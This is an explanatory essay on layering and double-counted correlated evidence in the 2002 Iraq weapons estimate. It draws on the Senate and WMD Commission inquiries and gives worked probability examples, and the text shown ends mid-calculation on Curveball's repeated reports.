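# Layering and correlated evidence in the Iraq weapons assessments, and the same errors in judging AI programs

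## The October 2002 estimate and the two inquiries into it

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies told the President and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. All three judgments were wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee and a presidential commission later traced, in separate inquiries, how the agencies had reached them.

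Many of the faults the investigators found were in spying and management, including too few sources, weak checks on those sources, and warnings that never reached the people who needed them. Two others were faults of reasoning, which can occur wherever people judge something hidden from indirect signs. Layering means building a judgment mainly on earlier judgments without carrying their uncertainty forward. Double counting correlated evidence means giving full separate weight to items that tend to be right or wrong together because they share a source, a premise or a method of collection. Outsiders who judge an AI developer's progress from chip estimates, building permits and satellite images risk both errors.

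### How the agencies wrote the estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative written judgment on a national security question. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the usual procedure. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which serves all the agencies, manages the drafting. Specialists from each agency comment on the draft and debate it in meetings, and an agency that fails to persuade the others may write a dissenting footnote. A board of agency heads then approves the text. The estimate formally belongs to the Director of Central Intelligence (George Tenet in 2002), whom the other agencies cannot outvote.

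Five agencies matter most in the Iraq case. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) worked on every kind of weapon. The Department of Energy is the government's main source of nuclear expertise. The State Department has its own analysts in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC) specializes in conventional weapons, such as rockets.

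The October 2002 estimate was produced in less than three weeks, though an estimate typically takes three to six months. On September 9, 2002, while Congress was debating military action, Senator Richard Durbin wrote to Tenet to ask for it, and three other members of the Intelligence Committee sent similar requests over the next eight days. The agencies had not written a full joint assessment of Iraq's weapons since December 2000 and had never devoted a National Intelligence Estimate to them, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate report. To save time, the officers in charge began with language from existing papers. They circulated a draft on September 23 and held one all-day meeting with the specialists on September 25, and the board approved the estimate on October 1. They skipped the usual review by a panel of outside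 experts. The Council's vice chairman later told Senate staff that such a panel would only have been "an amen chorus", since nobody outside held a different view.

### What they judged and what the search found

After the invasion, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence sent a team, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* by Charles Duelfer, the Director's special adviser on the subject. The comparison below draws on the declassified key judgments of the estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), and on the presidential WMD Commission's account of Iraq, *Case Study* (2005).

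| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | Stated confidence | Iraq Survey Group's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon within the decade | Moderate | Iraq made no attempt to rebuild after 1991, and its ability to do so decayed |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants for making agents; most of the program was larger than before the 1991 Gulf War | High | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992; no evidence of mobile plants |
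| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production of mustard gas and nerve agents and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons | High that Iraq had such weapons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
| Drones | Iraq was developing small drones, "probably" to deliver biological agents | None listed | The drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that broke the UN range limit of 150 km, and perhaps a few dozen hidden Scuds | High that Iraq had banned missiles | Right about the range; no Scuds after 1991 |

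Some agencies disagreed with parts of the estimate. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) saw a limited nuclear effort but no compelling evidence of a larger one. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program but rejected the main evidence, a set of aluminum tubes that most agencies believed were parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The head of Air Force intelligence thought Iraq's drones were too small to have been built mainly to spread biological or chemical agents.

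The three weapons judgments also went well beyond the same agencies' recent assessments. In December 2000 the agencies had seen no major steps toward a nuclear program and could not confirm that Iraq had made biological agents. As late as early 2002 they put the chemical stockpile at 10 to 100 tons and had no evidence of large-scale production. The WMD Commission traced each shift largely to one kind of evidence: the tubes in the nuclear case; an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented his story, in the biological case; and satellite pictures of trucks at ammunition depots in the chemical case.

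The agencies admitted in the key judgments that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programs and had little on the chemical stockpile. But they also stated with high confidence that they were failing to detect portions of those programs. The Senate Intelligence Committee objected to this way of expressing doubt because it suggested to readers that Iraq probably had more than the agencies could see, although dormant programs would have left the same gap in the record.

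The Iraq Survey Group's findings also have limits, because its investigators relied heavily on interviews with captured officials, many of whom feared prosecution and blamed people who were dead or had fled. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the group's report on Saddam Hussein's aims, nevertheless concluded that he wanted to recreate his weapons capability once UN sanctions ended, though he had no written plan for it. The agencies' judgments were therefore much closer to the group's findings on his aims than on his weapons. Duelfer told the Senate in October 2004 that he could not rule out some leftover stocks from before 1991 but judged that none existed, RFE/RL reported.

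### Who investigated, and what they could read

The Senate inquiry began in June 2003 under Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, and John D. Rockefeller IV, its Democratic vice chairman. Some of the Committee's members had asked for the estimate. Staff interviewed more than 200 people and read tens of thousands of pages. Their task was to determine whether the judgments were reasonable given the intelligence behind them, and whether anyone had put political pressure on the analysts. They tried to ignore what the search in Iraq had found until they had finished with the prewar material. The Committee left the question of whether the judgments were accurate to a later report, *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006).

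President George W. Bush created the second inquiry in February 2004. The White House's *Executive Order Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* (2004) provided for up to nine members, all chosen by Bush, and directed them to compare the prewar intelligence on Iraq with the Iraq Survey Group's findings. The co-chairs were Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal appeals judge. The commission reported in March 2005.

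Both kinds of inquiry are useful. As the Committee pointed out, a conclusion can be right or wrong whether or not the analyst was careful, so comparing the estimate with the facts cannot by itself show whether the reasoning was bad. That also requires reviewing the information the analysts had at the time, as the Committee's staff did.

The White House refused to give the Committee the President's Daily Brief, the set of short intelligence articles that the President receives each morning. The Committee wrote that without the briefs it could not fully determine whether the agencies' judgments had reached policymakers properly. The Commission did read the articles on Iraq's weapons, and it drew on them for one of its observations about correlated evidence, that a "daily drumbeat of reports" on one topic feels like confirmation even when every report has the same source.

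The Committee postponed the question of how politicians had used the intelligence to a second phase, and the Commission did not examine it, as the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* noted. Both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, although three Democratic senators disagreed in a supplement to the Senate report.

### The two errors in everyday form

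Layering means basing one guess on another. A neighbor's car is missing from the drive, so the family is probably away. If they are away in August, they are probably at the coast, and if they are at the coast, they probably won't be back before Sunday. If each guess has an 80 percent chance of being right when the one before it is right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The family might stay away until Sunday for some other reason, so 51 percent is a minimum for the conclusion. Someone who hears only that the family won't be back before Sunday can't tell that the claim rests on three guesses with only about an even chance of all being right.

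The Committee, which used the term "layering" in its report, called reasoning in stages a legitimate and often useful method that goes wrong when analysts lose track of the accumulated uncertainty. This can easily happen in a large organization. According to the Committee, the manager who approves an intelligence paper often has not read the raw reports it is based on. In the chemical weapons case, analysts reasoned in stages from a type of tanker truck to a claim about renewed weapons production.

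Correlated evidence misleads in another way. Even without a long chain of inference, one report can look like several. For example, someone reads in three newspapers that a minister has resigned and feels sure of it, but all three took the story from one news agency, which got it from one official. If the official was mistaken, all three papers are wrong.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and independence

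A little arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. The method is Bayes' theorem, in the form that Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, set out from experience as a CIA analyst. It needs two numbers. The prior odds are how likely a claim is, against its denial, before one considers the evidence in hand. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying them gives the revised odds:

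revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Zlotnick's example is a country that moves troops to a border. Suppose an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the prior odds of war were 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent, the revised odds are 2 to 4, or 33 percent. The analyst now has reason to think war more likely than before, but still less likely than peace. If the analyst had thought the move equally likely either way, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would not have changed, even if the move looked alarming.

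In the minister example, let the prior odds of a resignation again be 1 to 4, and let a newspaper report be four times more likely if the minister has resigned than if not. One report brings the odds to 4 to 4, or even. Three independent reports would multiply the prior odds by 64, giving odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of about 94 percent. But if the second and third papers print whatever the agency sends them, true or false, their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 once the first is known, and the probability stays at 50 percent. A reader who believes the 94 percent has double counted the evidence. Neither inquiry calculated probabilities for the Iraq judgments, so the worked numbers here and in later sections are illustrations, not a record of what the analysts thought.

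Items of evidence are independent when their errors have no common cause, so that each adds its full weight. Independence has to be judged with the truth of the claim held fixed, because good evidence ought to agree. Two sound thermometers show similar readings because both follow the temperature, and that agreement doesn't count against their independence. But they aren't independent if, on a day when the true temperature is 20 degrees, a reading of 23 on one makes 23 more likely on the other, perhaps because both hang in the same patch of sun.

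Pieces of evidence can be dependent even when no source has copied another. In another of Zlotnick's cases, a large country has already threatened a small neighbor, filled its broadcasts with propaganda and put its forces on alert. By then the only plausible alternative to invasion is very heavy pressure short of invasion, and a country applying that pressure would probably move troops to the border too. The troop movement is new information from a separate source, but the earlier evidence has reduced its likelihood ratio to about 1.

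Agreement among agencies deserves the same scrutiny as agreement among reports. The Energy Department voted for the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. One of the department's intelligence analysts told the Commission, in a remark quoted by the Arms Control Association, that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny the rebuilding. A vote cast for that reason would have been about as likely whether or not Iraq was rebuilding its program, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it adds little independent support for the judgment.

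## How a tanker truck became evidence of renewed chemical weapons production

The Senate Intelligence Committee used the term "layering" for assessments that analysts had built mainly from previous judgments, without substantial new reporting. It objected only when analysts failed to pass on the uncertainty of those earlier judgments. The committee described two of what it called many such cases in the October 2002 estimate. In one, the agencies based a sweeping judgment about biological weapons mainly on their belief that Iraq had mobile laboratories, and the other, about renewed chemical weapons production, began with a tanker truck.

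No agency dissented from the chemical weapons section of the estimate. The disagreements over aluminum tubes and drones at least appeared in footnotes that could make a reader pause, but the chemical section had no such warning.

### From the truck to restarted production

Analysts had good reasons to notice a "Samarra-type" truck, their name for a modified Mitsubishi water tanker. UN inspectors confirmed in 1991 that Iraq had used such trucks for decontamination (cleaning up chemical agent). In the 1980s the trucks had also escorted shipments from the chemical weapons complex at Samarra to places such as Kirkuk airfield, from which Iraqi planes attacked Kurdistan with chemical weapons. But according to the WMD Commission, it was never clear that Iraq used all of its Mitsubishi water tankers in this way.

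From March 2002 analysts saw trucks in satellite pictures carrying material to and from Iraqi ammunition depots. At about 11 sites they noticed signs that some of the loads might be chemical munitions. The Samarra-type truck was the most important of these signs. They also saw security patterns that they associated with the Special Republican Guard, which they believed protected parts of the weapons programs. At one site or more, someone had leveled the topsoil, perhaps to hide something. The WMD Commission set out the reasoning that followed in four steps:

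1. Samarra-type trucks were at suspect weapons sites.
2. Their presence meant chemical weapons activity.
3. The scale of the activity meant that Iraq had already deployed chemical weapons with its forces.
4. To have deployed them, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

The trucks really were at the sites. Everything after that was inference, and each inference had an ordinary alternative.

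The truck might have been there to supply water or fight fires. An analyst at the State Department's INR told Committee staff that the vehicle had several uses, and that a depot needs a fire truck for conventional munitions too because they carry some of the same hazards as chemical ones. A DIA analyst knew that the chemical program had used the vehicle before 1991 but not whether it still did. In July 2002 the agency that interprets satellite images, now called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), concluded only that analysts could not discount the truck as a tip-off. The Committee took this to mean that the truck might also appear at sites without chemical weapons. The leveled soil was just as ambiguous, since depots commonly grade the ground to reduce the risk of fire.

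Analysts inferred from the number of shipments that Iraq had deployed chemical weapons. They reasoned that if so many loads were chemical, the weapons must already have entered the military supply chain. In September 2002 the DIA wrote that unusual munitions transfers suggested Iraq was distributing chemical weapons before an expected American attack. But an army that expects an attack also moves its ordinary shells and rockets. After September 11, 2001, the agencies saw Iraqi units disperse in anticipation of American strikes, and the CIA found no evidence that the munitions being moved were chemical. In the spring and summer of 2002, analysts also judged most of the traffic at Iraqi depots to be conventional.

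After the war, investigators looked for signs that Iraqi troops had been given chemical weapons. Before the invasion, the agencies had received reports of a "red line" around Baghdad that would trigger a chemical attack if American forces crossed it. The Iraq Survey Group's *Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad*, an annex to its final report, concluded that the red line existed but was part of a conventional defense. It was the innermost of several defensive rings, where troops were to stop retreating and fight. Iraqi officers had first learned the scheme at the British military academy at Sandhurst in the 1950s. This conclusion is not certain, because the investigators could not find and question some of the key commanders. Their interviews also showed that many Iraqi generals believed a secret plan to use chemical weapons existed, although none of them knew any details. An informant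 in the Iraqi army could therefore have told a foreign intelligence service in good faith that some other unit had the weapons.

Analysts inferred renewed production from the volume of suspected chemical shipments. A CIA analyst told Committee staff that if Iraq had been moving chemical munitions, it must have produced the agent to fill them. According to the WMD Commission, the agencies considered the traffic "far too great" for leftover stocks. But UN inspectors had never accounted for some 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and in 1998 they had found that Iraq's mustard was still of high quality. These old shells could have explained some chemical shipments, so the case for new production depended on how many shipments were chemical. Analysts had estimated that number by treating ambiguous tanker trucks as evidence of chemical weapons.

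The estimate then said that Iraq was making mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX. Analysts could not tell sarin from VX in a satellite picture of a truck, so they compiled the list from the agents Iraq had made in the past and those they thought it could still make. The estimate's wording reads as if someone had seen the agents being made.

The wording became more certain elsewhere too. The DIA wrote in September that it had "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. A few weeks later it agreed to an estimate in which the agencies assessed that production had begun. No earlier paper that the Committee received from any agency had made that claim. The key judgments also stated without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", where the agencies had written "we believe" in 2000. The officer in charge of the chemical section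 said the line summarized the main text. Analysts from several agencies told Committee staff that "we judge" would have been more accurate.

### What the chain was worth

To see how much probability such a chain can lose, suppose there was a 0.6 chance that the trucks marked chemical weapons. If they did, suppose there was a 0.7 chance that Iraq had deployed the weapons with its forces, and if it had, a 0.7 chance that they came from new production. The chance that all three inferences hold is

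0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294

Iraq might still have restarted production even if one of these inferences was wrong. It could have been running a hidden plant, for example, whose output never went near the depots. If the chance of that is 0.1, the total becomes

0.294 + (0.706 × 0.1) = about 0.36

Each inference was more likely right than wrong, and an analyst could defend any of them. But an analyst who treats the earlier inferences as settled looks only at the last one and arrives at 0.7, concluding that Iraq had probably restarted production. Including the uncertainty in every inference gives 0.36, which means that Iraq probably had not.

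In general, let *c* be the chance that every step in a chain holds. It is the product of the chances of the separate steps, each taken on the assumption that the steps before it hold. Let *r* be the chance that the conclusion is true anyway if the chain breaks. Then

probability of the conclusion = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

A long chain can be strong. Ten steps that each have a 0.99 chance of holding give *c* a value of about 0.90. The truck inference was weak because its steps were only moderately likely and analysts had little reason to set *r* high.

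Even 0.6 is a generous figure for the trucks. Suppose that before looking for a tanker, an analyst thought one in five munitions movements at these depots was chemical, or odds of 1 to 4. To raise the probability to 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2, a Samarra-type truck would have to be six times as likely to accompany a chemical load as a conventional one. If depots often used water tankers when they moved ordinary explosives, the likelihood ratio was much lower. A ratio of 2 would raise the probability to only 0.33.

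The WMD Commission shows how doubt could disappear as work passed from one group to another. Imagery analysts saw signs that some trucks were possibly carrying chemical munitions. Chemical weapons specialists then concluded from the number of such shipments that Iraq was moving chemical munitions in significant volumes, although nobody had found out what was in the trucks. One of the specialists later called the judgment about the shipments "a kind of catalyst" for the broader conclusions.

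The agencies could have conveyed the doubt briefly by writing that Iraq might have resumed production, that this view rested mainly on a type of truck that also carried water, and that the shipments could have been ordinary ammunition. The Commission wrote that analysts should, at a minimum, report how uncertain their judgments are and how far they depend on narrow readings of particular indicators.

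### Evidence that could have bypassed the truck

A weak early step in an argument matters little when a later step has independent support. If a defector had brought out a mustard shell from an Iraqi artillery battery, the purpose of the tanker trucks would hardly have mattered. Analysts would have had direct evidence that Iraqi troops had chemical weapons, and 0.7 would have been roughly the right probability for renewed production.

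Direct evidence of production would have helped too. Suppose a chemical sample taken near a factory was ten times more likely to turn up if Iraq was making nerve agent than if it was not. The sample would raise a probability of 0.36 to about 0.85. Someone who ignored the trucks and started from 0.1 would reach about 0.53.

The Committee received no intelligence from before the estimate that confirmed, independently of the pictures, that the depot traffic involved chemical weapons. The agencies did give it seven reports from informants that Iraq was making chemical agents. But analysts had not considered these reports highly reliable, and they told Committee staff that they had based the judgment on production mainly on the trucks.

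The WMD Commission examined the informants whom the agencies had called most important and found serious problems:

- An Iraqi chemist who had defected described "tons" of VX coming out of mobile laboratories, which were very unlikely to have that capacity. He also described a single weapon that was nuclear, biological and chemical at once. Analysts dismissed these claims but accepted his statement that Iraq had learned to stabilize VX. The CIA later concluded that he was a fabricator.
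- Another informant reported a castor oil factory that could be used to make sarin. Castor beans can be used to make ricin, a different poison. Analysts knew this, and decided that the factory could probably make both.
- A third informant covered chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs, although Iraq was known for keeping such programs strictly apart. Each group of analysts saw only the reports on its own subject, so nobody noticed how unlikely it was that one person knew so much.

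Intercepted communications added little evidence. The agencies first cited more than two dozen intercepts as support for a revived chemical weapons program, but a later review found usable information in only a handful. Some chemical weapons analysts also became more confident because of the findings on biological weapons, which were themselves flawed.

Middling reports can add up to substantial evidence if they are independent. Six such reports, each only 1.5 times as likely if Iraq had resumed production as if it had not, would together multiply the odds by about 11 and raise a probability of 0.1 to about 0.56. But an informant who gets basic chemistry wrong may well have told the same story whether or not Iraq was making chemical weapons, which brings the ratio for that report close to 1. When analysts correct such a story until it makes sense, they make it more believable without learning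 anything new about Iraq. David Kay, who had run the Iraq Survey Group, told the Committee that the agencies' thinking resembled a train that always seemed to go in the same direction. Analysts added new evidence to the case for the existing conclusion and tended to throw aside what did not fit.

The WMD Commission thought it was sensible, given Iraq's history and secrecy, to believe that the country could still make chemical weapons. The mistake was to conclude from this that Iraq was actively producing them and had large new stocks.

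### How 100 tons went from a maximum to a minimum

Analysts had also reached the stockpile figure of 100 to 500 metric tons by building one judgment on another, starting with gaps in Iraq's accounts.

UN inspectors had been unable to verify how much chemical agent Iraq had made or what had happened to it. Besides the mustard shells, more than 1,500 tons of precursors, the chemicals used to make agent, were unaccounted for. Iraq might have hidden the missing material, destroyed it without keeping proper records, or lost track of it in the 1991 war, so the gap in the accounts did not show that Iraq still had any of it. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared weapons and precursors in 1991.

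In April 1999 the agencies used these gaps to estimate that Iraq had 10 to 100 tons of agent, and that it could make another 200 tons if it still had the missing precursors. In October 2002 they estimated that Iraq probably had at least 100 tons, which had been the top of the 1999 range. The WMD Commission traced the low end of the 2002 range to the 1999 figures.

The maximum of 500 tons was more than the 1999 figures could support. Even if Iraq had kept 100 tons and turned all the missing precursors into agent, the total would have been only 300 tons. In a footnote, the drafters explained that 500 tons took account of practical limits, such as how many weapons Iraq had to deliver the agent, and was close to what Iraq had held at the time of the 1991 war. The maximum was therefore a guess at what Iraq might have wanted and been able to use, and was only weak evidence of what it had in storage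 in 2002.

Analysts had no report of any increase in the stockpile. They told Committee staff that the suspected chemical shipments at depots were the main reason they had raised the figure and written that Iraq had added much of the agent in the past year. The same trucks were therefore used as evidence for both the claim about production and the claim about growing stocks. A reader who treated those claims as independent support for each other would have counted the trucks twice.

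The two judgments may have supported each other in the analysts' reasoning. In the WMD Commission's account of the stockpile figure, the claim that Iraq had added agent in the past year depended on the judgment that it had restarted production. In the Commission's account of the truck evidence, the analysts inferred restarted production from added stocks. Either inference is reasonable on its own, since new stocks have to come from somewhere, but using both adds no evidence.

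Some analysts doubted the figure at the time. INR's chemical weapons analyst told Committee staff that the 500-ton maximum had been calculated "very poorly". He didn't dissent, because 100 tons was a longstanding figure and he found "up to" 500 plausible. The DIA accepted the passage because it thought the wording made the uncertainty clear enough. The key judgments included the caveat that there was "little specific information" on the stockpile, but they didn't direct readers to the footnote explaining the calculation.

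In a follow-up paper in November 2002, the National Intelligence Council wrote that the agencies had "almost no information" on the size, composition or location of the stockpile. In another National Intelligence Estimate in January 2003, the agencies repeated without the earlier caveats that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of agent, and this time they described it as weaponized.

### More pictures of the same trucks

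Analysts inferred from the number of truck sightings that the weapons had reached Iraqi forces, and from the apparent rise in sightings in 2002 that production was recent. They made a mistake in this reasoning that would have misled them even if every Samarra-type truck had been carrying chemical weapons.

Until 2000, American satellites photographed Iraq mainly to support military operations in the no-fly zones. After recommendations that weapons sites get more attention, the number of pictures of them more than doubled in 2001 and 2002. In March 2002, the same month analysts began to see the new truck activity, the United States also expanded its coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites. The WMD Commission found that many analysts did not fully understand how the coverage had changed, and that the people who collected the pictures had not properly explained it.

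Suppose satellites take 100 pictures of Iraqi depots one year, and Samarra-type trucks appear in 20 of them. The next year the satellites take 225 pictures, and the trucks appear in 45.

| | Pictures | Pictures with trucks | Share with trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20 | 20 percent |
| Second year | 225 | 45 | 20 percent |

Sightings more than doubled, but trucks were no more common at the depots than before. If the trucks had appeared twice as often, analysts should have expected about 90 sightings in the second year.

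Dividing by the number of pictures solves the problem only if the pictures cover the same kinds of places. If satellites had photographed a site regularly for years, a higher share of pictures with trucks would suggest that something had changed. But the first picture of a truck at a rarely photographed depot would look like new activity even if trucks had been coming every week for a decade. According to the WMD Commission, analysts did not realize that they needed to separate the familiar sites from the newly photographed ones.

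CIA analysts gave the Commission a reasonable reply in March 2005. They had also seen activity fall in late 2002, while satellites were still taking more pictures than before, so the changes in activity could not be solely an effect of collection. This suggests that something in Iraq did change. But we can't tell from that drop how much activity there was before March 2002, when many of the sites had little coverage. A temporary burst of traffic would also be consistent with the Iraqi army dispersing ordinary ammunition before a war. The Commission itself argued only that the extra pictures might account for part of the apparent increase.

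Allowing for the extra pictures weakens the evidence for deployment, and therefore the case for production. The table applies this correction and the lower figure for the truck to the earlier worked example. The last column again includes a 0.1 chance that Iraq had restarted production even if a step in the chain was wrong.

| Assumption | Trucks mark chemical weapons | Weapons deployed | New production | All three hold | Probability of production |
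|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Water tankers fairly common at ordinary depots | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Extra pictures explain part of the increase | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Both corrections | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Trucks and deployment treated as certain | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

With both corrections, half of the remaining 0.18 comes from the chance that Iraq was making chemical weapons in a way that the trucks could not reveal.

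### The barracks at Al Musayyib

Al Musayyib was a Republican Guard barracks with an ammunition depot, and before the war analysts considered it one of the strongest cases. In 2002 they saw a tanker truck at a small, secured storage area, and cargo trucks coming and going there and at the main depot. Later they saw that the traffic had stopped, the tanker was gone, and the ground in and around the storage area had been leveled. They also remembered that Iraqi officials had tried to stall UN inspectors at the barracks in 1997.

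The pictures from Al Musayyib are easy to read as soldiers loading chemical shells, cleaning up and leaving. Secretary of State Colin Powell used them in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Analysts reported that activity at the site had expanded, but they had little to compare it with. The site had not been photographed regularly before March 2002, because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons.

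After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group investigated the 11 sites associated with suspected chemical shipments. It inspected in depth the two that analysts had thought showed the strongest signs of chemical weapons, including Al Musayyib, and found no chemical munitions at either. In June 2004 NGA finished a new study of its pictures of Al Musayyib, using the inspection results and interviews with the site's former commanders. It now judged the activity to be "conventional maintenance and logistical activity rather than chemical weapons." The leveled ground could have been routine work. NGA could not confirm that the security patterns were related to the Special Republican Guard, and one person interviewed after the war said the activity involved miscellaneous jobs for the depot. For some of the other suspicious signs, the pictures could neither confirm nor rule out an innocent explanation.

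NGA's new reading should not count as independent of the Iraq Survey Group's findings, since it relied partly on the group's inspections and interviews. Former commanders also had reasons to deny having handled banned weapons. NGA cautions that imagery alone can neither prove nor disprove a link to chemical weapons. The physical searches are better evidence. The Iraq Survey Group recovered 53 chemical munitions across Iraq and concluded that all of them predated the 1991 war.

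The CIA eventually abandoned the judgment that the trucks had supported. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2006) reproduced a paper from the agency's review of its Iraq work, "Iraq: No Large-Scale Chemical Warfare Efforts Since Early 1990s", in an appendix.

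## How about a hundred reports came from one man

The agencies had many pictures but few good informants on Iraq's chemical weapons, while on biological weapons they seemed to have plenty of testimony. By October 2002 their files held about a hundred reports that Iraq was making biological agents in laboratories on trailers, where inspectors could not find them. Nearly all of these reports came from one man, known as Curveball.

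He made a large difference to the estimate. An INR analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that without his reports, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile program and was trying to buy components for one.

### Who checked what

The official inquiries do not name the foreign service that questioned Curveball, but *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of declassified documents, identifies it as the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Curveball, who called himself a chemical engineer, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. BND officers interviewed him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the DIA that collected intelligence from human sources.

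Defense HUMINT sent 95 of Curveball's reports to the other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA issued another five in 2000, after its analysts met German intelligence officers. Curveball described seven mobile plants, one of which had supposedly begun making biological agent in 1997. He also said an accident in 1998 had killed 12 workers.

The BND would not let American officers question him, and the Americans did not get his exact words. He spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans translated what he said into German, and Defense HUMINT translated the German into English. A CIA analyst told Senate staff that some misunderstandings had arisen in the process.

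Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its officials told the WMD Commission that the service was only a "conduit" and that judging a source was the analysts' job. They considered a source validated if analysts found the information credible. But an analyst at a desk can check only whether a story is consistent, technically possible and plausible for someone in the job the source claims. Someone else has to find out whether the source held that job and what he hopes to gain by talking. The Commission pointed out that the CIA's operations officers routinely try to do this even for sources they cannot meet.

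The analysts who mattered most worked at WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons intelligence. In early 2000 they compared Curveball's story with earlier intelligence and found it plausible. It also fit the history of UN inspections, since Curveball said the program moved onto trailers in 1995, when inspectors were closing in on Iraq's fixed biological plants.

WINPAC had therefore checked Curveball's story, but Defense HUMINT treated that as a check of his honesty. The confusion carried over into the estimate, where the drafters called him a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The Commission concluded that they apparently meant only that his claims were technically plausible. An ordinary reader would have thought that somebody had confirmed he was honest.

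One American, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, did meet Curveball before the war. The official went in May 2000 to find out whether Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, which might have supported his account of the accident. The result was inconclusive. But the official noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had told the Americans he spoke none.

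By early 2001 the BND was reporting that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not locate him. The CIA's operations officers shared this with WINPAC but not with analysts at other agencies. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he reported, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

The early warnings that he drank and hid from his handlers were good reasons to investigate him before relying on him so heavily. They did not rule out that he had worked in a weapons plant, and the Commission itself thought they pointed to instability more than to dishonesty.

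### "Multiple sensitive sources"

In December 2000 the agencies openly attributed the claim that Iraq had produced biological agents to "credible reporting from a single source". In September 2002 Tenet told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units. In the October estimate, the agencies attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources".

Taken literally, the phrase was accurate, because three other people had also described mobile facilities. The table follows the Commission's count.

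| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What he described | What became of the reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | Seven mobile production plants | The CIA judged it fabricated and recalled it in May 2004 |
| Second source, an asylum seeker | 1 | Transportable plants at an arms factory | He took it back in October 2003, but nobody recalled the report |
| Source linked to the Iraqi National Congress | 1 | A decision in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall the report |
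| Fourth source | 1 | Fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The CIA found that he was not the direct source |

One source had supplied nearly all the information, and the other three were weak, but a policymaker who reads "multiple sensitive sources" will probably imagine several of roughly equal importance.

The second source gave his only report in June 2001. When satellite pictures of the site he named showed no mobile plant, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it. The official who had met Curveball later reminded a colleague that analysts had put little trust in the report when it arrived, and asked why they were using it now.

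The third man, an Iraqi major, came to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that campaigned for Saddam Hussein's overthrow. He described laboratories for research, not production, and said he did not know exactly what research went on in them. According to the Committee, the officer who questioned him thought he had embellished his information and that someone had coached him. Defense HUMINT left these concerns out of its report and called him reliable.

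Little is public about the fourth source, and the Committee's pages about him are mostly blacked out. The Committee received eight reports from him, although the Commission counts only one on mobile fermentation units. His information came from someone else, whom a foreign service refused to identify to the Americans for fear of leaks. The information may have been true, but the Americans could not assess that person's honesty or access.

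In October 2002, the agencies had Curveball's reports and three others. Analysts had put little faith in one, another came from a man already declared a fabricator, and the agencies did not know the origin of the third. They could have told policymakers that nearly all the reporting on mobile plants came from one defector, and that no American intelligence officer had been allowed to question him about it.

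### Why the hundredth report adds almost nothing

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a source is honest. An honest source always reports mobile laboratories if Iraq has them, and reports them by mistake 5 percent of the time if it doesn't. A fabricator reports them either way.

If the laboratories exist, a report is certain under these assumptions. If they don't, the chance of a report is

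(0.7 × 0.05) + 0.3 = 0.335

The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.335, or about 3.0. For someone who began with even odds, the first report raises the probability that the laboratories exist to 75 percent.

Now the source makes a second report. Assume, generously, that an honest source's second mistake would be independent of his first, so that he makes both only 0.05 × 0.05 of the time. If there are no laboratories, the chance of two reports is

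(0.7 × 0.0025) + 0.3 = about 0.302

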